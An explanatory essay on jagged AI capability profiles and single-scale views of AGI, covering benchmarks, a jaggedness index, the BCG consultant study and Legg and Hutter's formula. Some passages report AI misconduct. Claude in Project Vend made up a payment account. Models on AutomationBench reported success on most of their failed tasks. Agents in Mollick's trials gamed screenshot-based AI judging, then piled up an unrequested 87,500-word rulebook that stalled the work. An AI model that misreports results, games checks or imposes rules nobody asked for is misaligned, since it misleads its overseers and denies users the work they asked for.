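# Jagged AI capability profiles and the idea of a single path to AGI

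## What a jagged capability profile is and what "one path" could mean

The best AI models beat the most capable people at some tasks and fail at others that almost any adult would get right. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged". Much discussion of AI assumes that the field is moving towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system with abilities as broad as a human's, and that each new model is a little closer to it than the last. Jaggedness raises the question of whether such models can be placed on a single scale of generality at all, and whether "AGI" then refers to a threshold, a region with vague edges, or nothing. The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on how the words are defined.

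OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra is a good example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the goal by exploring. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the games first came out. Yet when Astra was shown a photograph of library shelves and asked whether two more books would fit, it answered on all three attempts that there was too little space, even though the shelf has gaps. Models from Google and Anthropic gave the same wrong answer. The photograph comes from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), the launch page for a test of everyday visual understanding. Elorian chose the example as a showcase, so it doesn't indicate how often such mistakes happen.

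### Profiles, baselines and floors

Both tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A system's capability profile is the list of its scores on many benchmarks, kept separate rather than added together.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes three ways to choose which abilities to list in a profile. Testers can use the ten or twenty broad abilities that psologists use to describe human cognition, such as memory and reasoning. They can use practical skills, of which one European catalogue of occupations has about 14,000. Or they can use the tasks people use AI for, which change from year to year. A short list can hide a spike or a gap, but a very long one is no use to a reader.

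The scores also depend on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and prompts. Astra's 96% is a result for the model combined with OpenAI's own adapter, which carried the model's hidden reasoning over from one step to the next.

A capability profile is jagged if its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern, so that people's sense of what is difficult predicts them badly. The human baseline may be one individual, the average adult, a group of experts, or all humans combined, with the best person doing each task. Morris and colleagues point out that people are uneven too, so they call a model "smooth" when its peaks and valleys match the human ones, however high or low the whole profile is.

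Suppose the average adult scores 80 at recognising objects in photographs and 30 at algebra, and that human scores spread equally widely on both tests. The spread matters because Morris and colleagues measure distance from the baseline in standard deviations of human scores. A system that scores 60 and 10 is weak but smooth, since it falls 20 points short on each test. A system with 95 and 45 is strong and also smooth, while one with 30 and 80 is jagged, although its average is the same as the adult's. A system with 55 and 55 is jagged too, even though its two scores are equal, and a person who expected it to recognise objects well and do algebra badly would be wrong about both. Changing the baseline can change whether a system counts as jagged. Compared with mathematicians who score 80 and 95, the system with 95 and 45 is very jagged.

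A system's floor is the level it reaches on its weakest relevant ability. The floor depends on which abilities count as relevant, because a long enough list will always contain something that a given system cannot do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses "floor" in a different sense, for how dependably a model gets easy things right. Its benchmark has 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants. In one public example, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Under a stricter rule, where a family counts only if all sixteen answers are correct (four tries at each variant), the same five averaged 85.8%. Those models could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures under the strict rule are mostly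 lapses in abilities they have.

The exam is good evidence that models are unreliable on easy questions, but it is less clear whether people would do better. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reported that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, against 97.8% for the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues had also kept only seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong in advance. Showing that models are less reliable than people would require people's score under the all-sixteen rule.

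### Where the word comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in 1988, before it was called jagged. He noticed that computers could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with apparently basic ones. As Morris and colleagues summarise his finding, high-level reasoning took less computation than low-level perception. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and it still partly holds. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols. Testers have also begun to look at movement. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is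 then tested on ten new scenes.

Language models showed a version of the puzzle that did not involve bodies. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could handle complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a study based on an experiment with management consultants. According to Morris and colleagues, the phrase meant that the boundary between tasks AI could and could not take over did not match how hard people found them.

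In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner traces the word to Ethan Mollick, one of the study's authors, and says that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped to popularise it. Mollick shares the credit with his co-authors in an interview, Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*. Toner also shows an adapted version of Mollick's diagram, in which a dashed line runs through tasks that seem about equally hard to people. The frontier of what AI can do crosses back and forth over this line, so some of those tasks lie well inside the frontier and others outside. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, similarly describes a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do. For comparing systems, a profile of scores is more informative than a boundary because abilities come in degrees.

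In April 2025, Mollick applied the word to AGI itself, suggesting that the best models of the day were a "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they could be trusted. By November 2026, Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were no longer simple errors but failures of taste and judgment. Asked to recreate a famously hard literature course, the model produced a website that was accurate but joyless, and did not notice the problem until Mollick complained. This description of the gaps may well be right for work at a computer. It is less true of looking at pictures, which make up more than half of Kelly and colleagues' exam, where Fable 5.2 answered every question correctly in only 73.7% of the question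 families.

### Three claims in one phrase

Toner treats a chart from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, as the purest case of expecting jaggedness to go away. As computation increases, the chart's line rises from GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler to GPT-3 at the level of an elementary schooler and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high schooler, then continues straight to an automated AI researcher.

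Anyone who takes the chart at face value accepts three separate claims. The first is that one number can rank all systems, since the chart plots every model on the same vertical axis (one measure). The second is that systems gain abilities in one order, here the order of a child's schooling (one order of acquisition). The third is that all progress leads to the same end (one destination). People who speak of a single path to AGI may mean any of these.

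The claim about one measure is the easiest to examine on paper. Suppose three systems are scored out of 100 on two abilities, and system A has the profile (90, 20), B has (60, 60) and C has (95, 30). One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. C dominates A because it is better on both abilities, so it ranks above A whatever importance anyone gives to each ability, as long as both count for something.

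Neither A nor B dominates the other, so ranking them requires weights. If the first ability gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, A's total is 90*w* + 20(1 − *w*), or 20 + 70*w*, while B's is 60 whatever the weights. A is therefore ahead when *w* is above 4/7 (about 0.57) and behind when it is below.

| Weights (first, second) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 76 | 60 | 82 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 55 | 60 | 62.5 |
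| 0.3, 0.7 | 41 | 60 | 49.5 |

C beats A in every row. A beats B in the first row and loses to it in the other two, although neither system has changed.

Giving every benchmark equal weight still favors some abilities over others, depending on which benchmarks are chosen. A tester who averages two mathematics benchmarks and one drawing benchmark has given mathematics double weight without saying so. A rule can also rank systems without adding their scores. Ranking the systems by their floors gives B 60, C 30 and A 20, so B comes first by a wide margin. The two rules differ in compensability, which is how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Compensability is high for a weighted sum and zero for a floor.

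Anyone can still compute a single number, and when one system dominates another, the number will reflect that. The problem arises only for pairs like A and B, where neither dominates, and how much it matters depends on how common such pairs are among real systems.

The other two claims can be true or false independently of this one. Suppose every system will eventually reach (100, 100), but one gets there by way of (90, 20) and another by way of (20, 90). They develop the abilities in different orders, and midway their ranking depends on the weights. This is close to Toner's own position. She thinks AI may well overtake people at most or all things in the long run, but still expects the abilities to come at very different times. She compares this to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will certainly even out, but for a long while anything inside the box is exposed to swirls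 and hot spots.

Systems can also acquire abilities in a common order without having a common measure of progress, though this case is a little trickier. If abilities were simply present or absent, a fixed order would rank the systems, because the one further along would have every ability the others had and more. When abilities come in degrees, a fixed order no longer guarantees a ranking. Suppose a system has acquired an ability once it scores 20. A and B may both have acquired the first ability before the second, but which is ahead still depends on how the abilities are weighted. They need not end up with the same profile either, since A could keep specialising forever.

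People can share a common measure without learning things in the same order or ending up with the same strengths. The decathlon's scoring tables turn ten events into one total that can rank any two athletes, using weights the athletes accept. The athletes have not all learned the events in the same order, and nobody expects them to end up with the same strengths. The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar total for AI models, the Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them on real tasks from Epoch's own work. Neither met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The index may still rank the models correctly, because a model can be first without being good enough for the job.

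Some researchers accept one of the claims and reject another. Morris and colleagues deny that AI is heading for a smooth, human-like endpoint, but they still use AGI as a measure of a system's floor, the level of its weakest capabilities.

### General, universal, and four answers

An ability is general if it extends over a wide range of tasks, and universal if it extends over all of them. People have general ability, but nobody has universal ability. Several well-known definitions of AGI require only general ability. Mollick's working definition is "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer, and OpenAI's, which Morris and colleagues quote, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A single failure, such as misjudging a bookshelf, is therefore enough to refute a claim of universal ability but is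 only weak evidence against a claim about most tasks.

Definitions of AGI have also changed in how wide a range of tasks they require. Toner describes a gradual shift over the past few years from AI that can do everything a human can do to AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, which leaves out every manual job.

There are four main views of what the term AGI refers to. On the first, ability lies on a single scale, and AGI is a matter of how high a system is on it. On the second, AGI requires every relevant ability to reach a threshold, so excelling at one cannot make up for falling short in another. On the third, AGI is a range of capability profiles with vague boundaries. Some systems are clearly inside it and some clearly outside, but there may be no fact of the matter about those in between. On the fourth, the term refers to nothing, and people would do better to describe what each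 system can and cannot do.

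## What has been found about uneven AI performance

All four views have to fit the same observations. The earliest large set comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), the study that gave the jagged frontier its name. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and measured how their work changed. The results therefore describe people working with a model, not a model working alone. GPT-4 was the strongest model available at the time but is now several generations old, so the numbers don't describe current models.

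### The consultants' experiment

The 758 participants were about 7% of the BCG consultants who do not manage others. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to tasks they called "inside the frontier", which GPT-4 could do well, and 373 to a task "outside the frontier", where GPT-4 tended to go wrong. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to measure their initial skill. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to continue without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write prompts.

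The inside tasks were 18 steps of one project. Consultants had to think up a shoe for a neglected market or sport and plan everything up to its launch. The steps included listing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire the staff. Three graders, who did not know which consultants had used AI, marked each answer from 1 to 10.

The outside task was a business case with one right answer. Consultants received a spreadsheet of a fictional company's figures and notes from interviews with insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 was given all the material but missed those details and recommended the wrong brand.

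The averages below come from the journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026).

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Inside: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Inside: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Outside: consultants with the right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
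| Outside: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Outside: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the inside tasks, the two groups with AI, taken together, completed 12.2% more tasks than the group without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers of about 32% higher quality. The 2023 working paper had reported a quality gain of more than 40%. Design students with experience in footwear later regraded all the answers and found a slightly larger gain than the original graders had, so the original graders, who were business students, were probably not just impressed by fluent prose.

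On the outside task, consultants with AI were right less often than those without it, by 19 percentage points on average. (The journal abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but 84.5% of the group without AI were right, so the relative drop is about 23%.) Consultants who received the overview of prompting did worse than those with GPT-4 alone, although a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect.

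The last row of the table shows ratings from separate graders, who did not know the correct recommendation and judged only how clear and persuasive each argument was. They preferred the reports written with AI, even among those that recommended the wrong brand. A manager reading those reports would have had less warning of a mistake than usual.

### What one task can establish

The researchers looked for a problem that consultants would do well and GPT-4 badly, and they pretested and revised it several times until they had one. This single task shows that such problems exist and that trained people can fail to recognise one in their own field. Because the researchers designed it for this purpose, it doesn't show how common such problems are in ordinary work at BCG.

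The accuracy people lost in the experiment depended on how far they trusted GPT-4 as well as on what it could do, so the loss does not directly measure the model's capability profile. If every consultant had checked GPT-4's recommendation against the interviews, the loss might have disappeared without any change to the model. A direct test of jaggedness would need many tasks, people's ratings of how hard each one is, and the model's own score on each. The researchers meant the two sets of tasks to be comparably complex, but they graded one for quality and the other as right or wrong, so the gain and the loss cannot be put on the same scale. The plan they registered in advance did not mention a jagged frontier, an idea they introduced later to interpret the results.

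Later studies confirm that AI helps unevenly, but their results differ on who benefits. In the working paper, consultants who started below average improved their scores by 43%, and those above average by 17%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare this result with findings from three other settings. In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found gains mainly among less skilled workers. Choi and Schwarcz found that weak law students did much better in exams with AI help, while strong ones did worse. Among small business owners in Kenya, Otis and colleagues found no effect on average, but strong performers gained from the AI's advice and weak ones did worse.

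A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues also discuss, found that AI tends to help people more with producing ideas and text than with making decisions. The BCG results fit this pattern, since the tasks inside the frontier were mostly writing and the task outside it was a decision. If this pattern explains the results, part of the frontier was more regular than "jagged" implies, and a consultant who knew the pattern could have predicted which side the brand question would fall on.

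### Examples from 2024 and 2025

Much of the other early evidence consists of pairs of successes and failures. Toner used several in her October 2025 talk. For example, by late 2024 the best models correctly answered about half the questions in GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions whose answers are hard to look up. The same models performed poorly when asked whether two lines in a simple drawing crossed once or twice, a task Toner guessed her three-year-old would be able to do within a year.

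In Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, with a fridge and a payment terminal. Claude chose the stock, set prices, chatted with customers and made sales. But at one point it told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sometimes gave customers a payment account it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked what they cost.

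The line drawing is better evidence than Project Vend because almost any adult would get it right, which makes the comparison with people easy. No human shopkeeper ran the same fridge for the same pestering customers, so Project Vend has no measured human baseline. Still, few shopkeepers would turn down $85 of profit, and none would make the mistake of promising to appear in a blazer despite having no body. Such examples also go out of date quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same questions.

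### Measuring unevenness

A collection of odd failures cannot show whether one model is more jagged than another, or whether models are becoming less so. For that, Morris and colleagues propose a measure. They take a model's score *x* on a task, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the standard deviation *σ*, which describes how widely people's scores are spread around that average:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

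A model with a *z*-score of 1 is one standard deviation above the human average, which is better than about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues then clip the *z*-scores at a limit such as 3, so scores above 3 count as 3 and scores below −3 count as −3. Without this limit, one task at which a computer is thousands of times better than any person would outweigh all the others. The list of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile.

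The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of that list. For *N* tasks with clipped scores *z*ᵢ and an average of *z̄*,

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

A model has a *J* of 0 if it is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task. With a clipping limit of 3, the highest possible *J* is 3, which occurs when a model is at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the other half.

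Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, on which people averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2% on it, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | AIME score | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 score | *z* | Average *z* | *J* |
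|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z*-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are about 3.01 apart, which gives 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's are 1.82 apart, which gives 0.91. The newer model is better at both tests, and it is less jagged because it improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 in mathematics.

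Some of that smoothing comes from the tests' maximum scores. The maximum on AIME is 15, which corresponds to a *z*-score of 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that, so its *z*-score could barely rise further, however much better at mathematics it became. A perfect score on the puzzles corresponds to a *z*-score of only 1.57, so a model with full marks on both tests would have a *J* of 0.47, even though neither test could detect any weakness in it.

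The human baselines also differ. The contest attracts people who are good at mathematics, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts, while the puzzle scores come from ordinary people. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 on the contest, with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about eight standard deviations above them. With that gap clipped to 3, *J* would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model.

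The choice of tasks matters just as much. If a tester added a second mathematics contest on which Gemini 2.5 Pro again had a *z*-score of 1.99, the model's *J* would fall to 1.42. It would seem less jagged only because the tester had tested its strong subject twice. Benchmark averages have the same problem.

Clipping also hides how high the peaks are. For example, a model might be 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 1 below at another, while its successor is 30 above at the first and level with people at the second. *J* falls from 2 to 1.5, although the actual gap between the two abilities has grown from 4 standard deviations to 30. Someone worried about a model that is extremely good at one dangerous task would be wrong to take comfort from a falling *J*, and would find the unclipped profile more useful.

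Morris and colleagues offer their numbers as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later work. Two tests can't establish that the performance of Google's models is becoming more even in general. The method is useful because testers must state which people they are comparing a model with, and on what.

They also suggest comparing the jaggedness that benchmarks measure with the jaggedness that users experience. The two can differ if users don't know how to get the best out of a model, or if the benchmarks don't resemble real work. The BCG consultants experienced jaggedness as users, on a brand question that looked like their usual cases.

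### GPT-6 Astra's scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a long table comparing the model's results with those of competitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of routine office work. These two percentages do not establish that Astra is brilliant at mathematics and poor at clerical tasks, although that may be true.

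*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is a demanding test built at Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. A model receives one instruction and has to carry it out across simulated email, calendars, spreadsheets and customer databases. In one task, two meetings clash, and the model has to look up in a spreadsheet which kind of meeting takes priority, mark the other meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary containing both meetings' ID numbers. A program then checks the final state of every application, and the model gets no credit if any entry is wrong.

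The test's makers also made it hard on purpose, by experimenting to find what current models struggled with and then adding misleading records, similar names and company policies that override the obvious answer. In April 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 9.9%. Astra's 41.4% five months later was a large improvement.

The test lacks a human score, and without one, the same pair of model scores could come from a smooth model or a very jagged one. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematicians average 70% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and office workers average 14% on AutomationBench, with a standard deviation of 20 points on both. Astra would be about 1.4 standard deviations above people on each test, and its *J* would be almost 0. If the office workers averaged 90% instead, Astra would be 2.4 standard deviations below them on AutomationBench, and its *J* would be 1.9.

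The second case is probably closer to the truth. When Shepard and Salimans gave models a sheet of hints about where to look, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku solved around 80% to 100% of the tasks, so most of them are possible. A careful clerk would also avoid the typical errors, such as stopping a search too soon, or dealing with only some of the emails on a list and reporting that the work was finished. 72% of Opus 4.7's failures came with a claim of success, as did 91% of those by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But careful clerks also mistype things, and an all-or-nothing rule would penalize them for it. The size of the gap can only be guessed until a group of office workers takes the test.

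Comparing Astra with other models does not solve the problem. All five models with a score on both tests did far worse on AutomationBench:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 26.9% |

Either the models share a weakness at office work or the test is harder for everyone, including people. Scores from models alone can't settle which, but they can show how models differ from one another. Claude Fable 5 is well ahead of Claude Opus 5 in mathematics and well behind it in office work. Astra scores higher than all four rivals on these two tests, but not on every test in OpenAI's table. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and Astra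 57.2%.

Two models with the same total score may have different strengths. In April, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on AutomationBench, at 9.9% and 9.6%, yet Shepard and Salimans found that Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since a model that barely manages a task will sometimes fail it on a second attempt. Measuring how much would require running each model twice and comparing its results on each task.

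Astra's results in computer security show the problem with raw scores especially clearly. In all three of the tests below, a model must turn software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym, and 39.0% on a new version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built from flaws found between June and August 2026. A chart of these scores would show one high peak and two valleys, even though the tests measure roughly the same ability. The newer problems may be harder, or models may have already seen the older flaws in training, a possibility OpenAI had in mind when it built the new version.

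A model's score can depend as much on the harness, the software used to run the model on a test, as on the test itself. On ARC-AGI-3, for instance, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own adapter.

One entry in OpenAI's table does have a human baseline. Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the puzzles in the worked example by Morris and colleagues. Assuming the puzzles were equally difficult, this is 1.5 standard deviations above the human average in that example, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 1.0 below it. So at least in visual reasoning about coloured grids, AI went from clearly below the human average in 2025 to modestly above it by September 2026.

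Some abilities in a capability profile may also be untested, which is different from scoring low on them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), written after two executives suggested that AGI had arrived, compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the abilities involved. The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. For example, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Astra only formalised and checked the proof.

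### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Benchmarks such as AutomationBench require answers that a program can check. Shepard and Salimans exclude any task whose success depends on free-form judgment. A model could therefore do very well on such tests and still produce work that no one would want to read. In November 2026, Mollick looked for failures of this kind by giving Claude Fable 5.2 long, open-ended projects from several professions.

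On many of them, the model did as well as he would expect of a trained person. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console, for which he could find no public instructions. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games, all of which worked first time. He also told it to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before bidding opened. To produce sample issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments.

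Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of his MBA students at the end of a semester. That is a rough comparison with human work, based on one professor's judgment. He stopped the project before the model could run the business, so it showed how well the model plans a company but not whether it can manage one. The model estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

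The weaknesses were harder to define. Fable 5.2 built a literature course that Mollick complained was joyless, then replaced it with something like a children's game in which the player rang bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model gave confident interpretations without considering what W. H. Auden, the poet who had taught the original course, said about those poems. It could fix each problem within minutes, but it had not noticed any of them.

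*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the longest trial, in which Mollick had Fable 5.2 direct teams of AI agents in building three-dimensional worlds out of code. The teams made 328 worlds in two days, but the quality varied and they repeated one another. Three teams independently built a whirlwind of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. Mollick told the model to stop making new worlds and polish the ones it had.

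The agents tested "polish" by requiring each new version of a world to beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges, who looked at twelve fixed screenshots. The teams soon learned to improve only what was visible in those screenshots. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning there was a rulebook of 84 sections that Mollick had never asked for. Every new problem led to another rule, and the agents never deleted one. After twelve days the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words. Getting a world approved took most of a day, and output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. Mollick then had the model set up a separate team of agents to act as management consultants, and their reforms brought output back above thirty a day.

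A research paper had the same problem. When Mollick first read it, he thought it was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the model responded to each criticism by adding another analysis and cutting nothing, until the paper was 182 pages long. According to 新智元, nearly every project had agents whose job was to criticise or check the work, and they found errors, but none of them checked whether the work as a whole had become too long, too repetitive or no fun.

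These failures differ from inventing a payment account. Each step was reasonable, but the AI never stepped back to consider the work as a whole. Mollick thinks a large part of being an expert is knowing when one's work isn't yet good enough. He calls the current phase of jagged AGI exciting, though he wonders "a bit anxiously" how long it will last.

The trials are incomplete evidence about a capability profile. One person chose the projects and judged the results, with no scores and no people doing the same work for comparison. Mollick is not always sure whether the model lacked taste, had different taste from his, or was following a poor instruction. He admits that the rulebook began with his own vague request to polish. He also remarks that if creating a bureaucracy ruled out general intelligence, many people would fail the test. Whether the rulebook counts as jaggedness depends on what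 a human organisation would have done with 328 uneven worlds and the same one-line instruction, a comparison Mollick did not have.

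## The view that ability lies on one scale

Systems with uneven scores can still be ranked. GPT-3 was unreliable at simple arithmetic and GPT-6 Astra misjudged a bookshelf, but hardly anyone would doubt that GPT-6 Astra is more capable. People who think ability lies on one scale treat cases like this as typical. In their view, a system's odd failures lower its total a little, as one bad subject does on a school report. AGI is then a level on the scale, which a system can reach while still doing badly at a few things.

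### The ladder from mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, drew the best-known picture of such a scale. His essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, contrasts two lines. One runs from "village idiot" to Einstein, the range of people we meet. The other has a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein bunched together near the left end, and continues a long way to the right.

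Yudkowsky drew the second line to show how small the human range is. The essay assumes that intelligence has only one dimension and does not try to prove it. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, so their brains are far closer in design to each other than to a chimp's. The second line gives no reason to expect AI to slow down as it nears Einstein, as someone who puts him at the top of the scale might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to warn that an AI might seem to leap from stupid to brilliant when it had only crossed the narrow human stretch of the line.

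The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Both could be right, because Yudkowsky was measuring differences in brain design and Hofstadter may have been thinking of differences in achievement. A small change in a person's brain can make a large difference to what they discover. The diagram puts minds in order but has no unit, so people who agree on the order can still disagree about how far apart the minds are.

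The best models quickly rose past the median tester on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which suggests that the human range can be narrow for a single ability. But a jagged system crosses the human range at different times for different abilities, so there may be no single moment when it passes the village idiot or Einstein.

### Aschenbrenner's chart

Aschenbrenner (2024) used a ladder of ability to forecast AI progress. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and that better algorithms had about the same effect. Together these make a tenfold increase each year, or ten-thousandfold over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He added gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can act on its own.

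By his account, AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high schooler in those four years. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, which would make AGI "strikingly plausible" by then. His argument starts from a trend in the inputs to models and uses school stages to translate that trend into abilities.

The weak part of the argument is its translation of GPT-4's ability into that of a high schooler. A critique published by Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls this comparison the argument's first "leap of faith". The label is a rough average of strengths and weaknesses that no actual student has. GPT-4 helped management consultants write much better marketing plans, which few high schoolers could do, but even the best models of late 2024 failed at counting how often two lines cross, which a high schooler could do easily.

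Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky also differ on the distances between levels of ability. Aschenbrenner's unit of progress is the gap between a preschooler and a high schooler, which would be barely visible on Yudkowsky's line. Measuring how far one system is ahead of another requires a scale with a defined unit.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most ambitious attempt to define one came from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

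Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
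- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Almost any task can be an environment in this sense. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent gets a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. A cleverer agent would also keep track of the results, in case the coins were biased.

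There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose one agent earns 0.6 in each of two simple environments, with programs 3 and 5 bits long, while a specialist earns a perfect 1 in a game that takes 20 bits to describe. If they earn nothing elsewhere, the first agent scores 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.094. The specialist scores about 0.000001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and could do nothing else, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

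Legg and Hutter's measure is the purest form of the one-scale view because it gives every agent a single number, however jagged its abilities. An agent's failures are just low terms in a very long sum. Unlike an IQ score, which places a person within a group, the number is calculated without a human baseline. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score highly, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses and some learning algorithms might do better across all possible environments.

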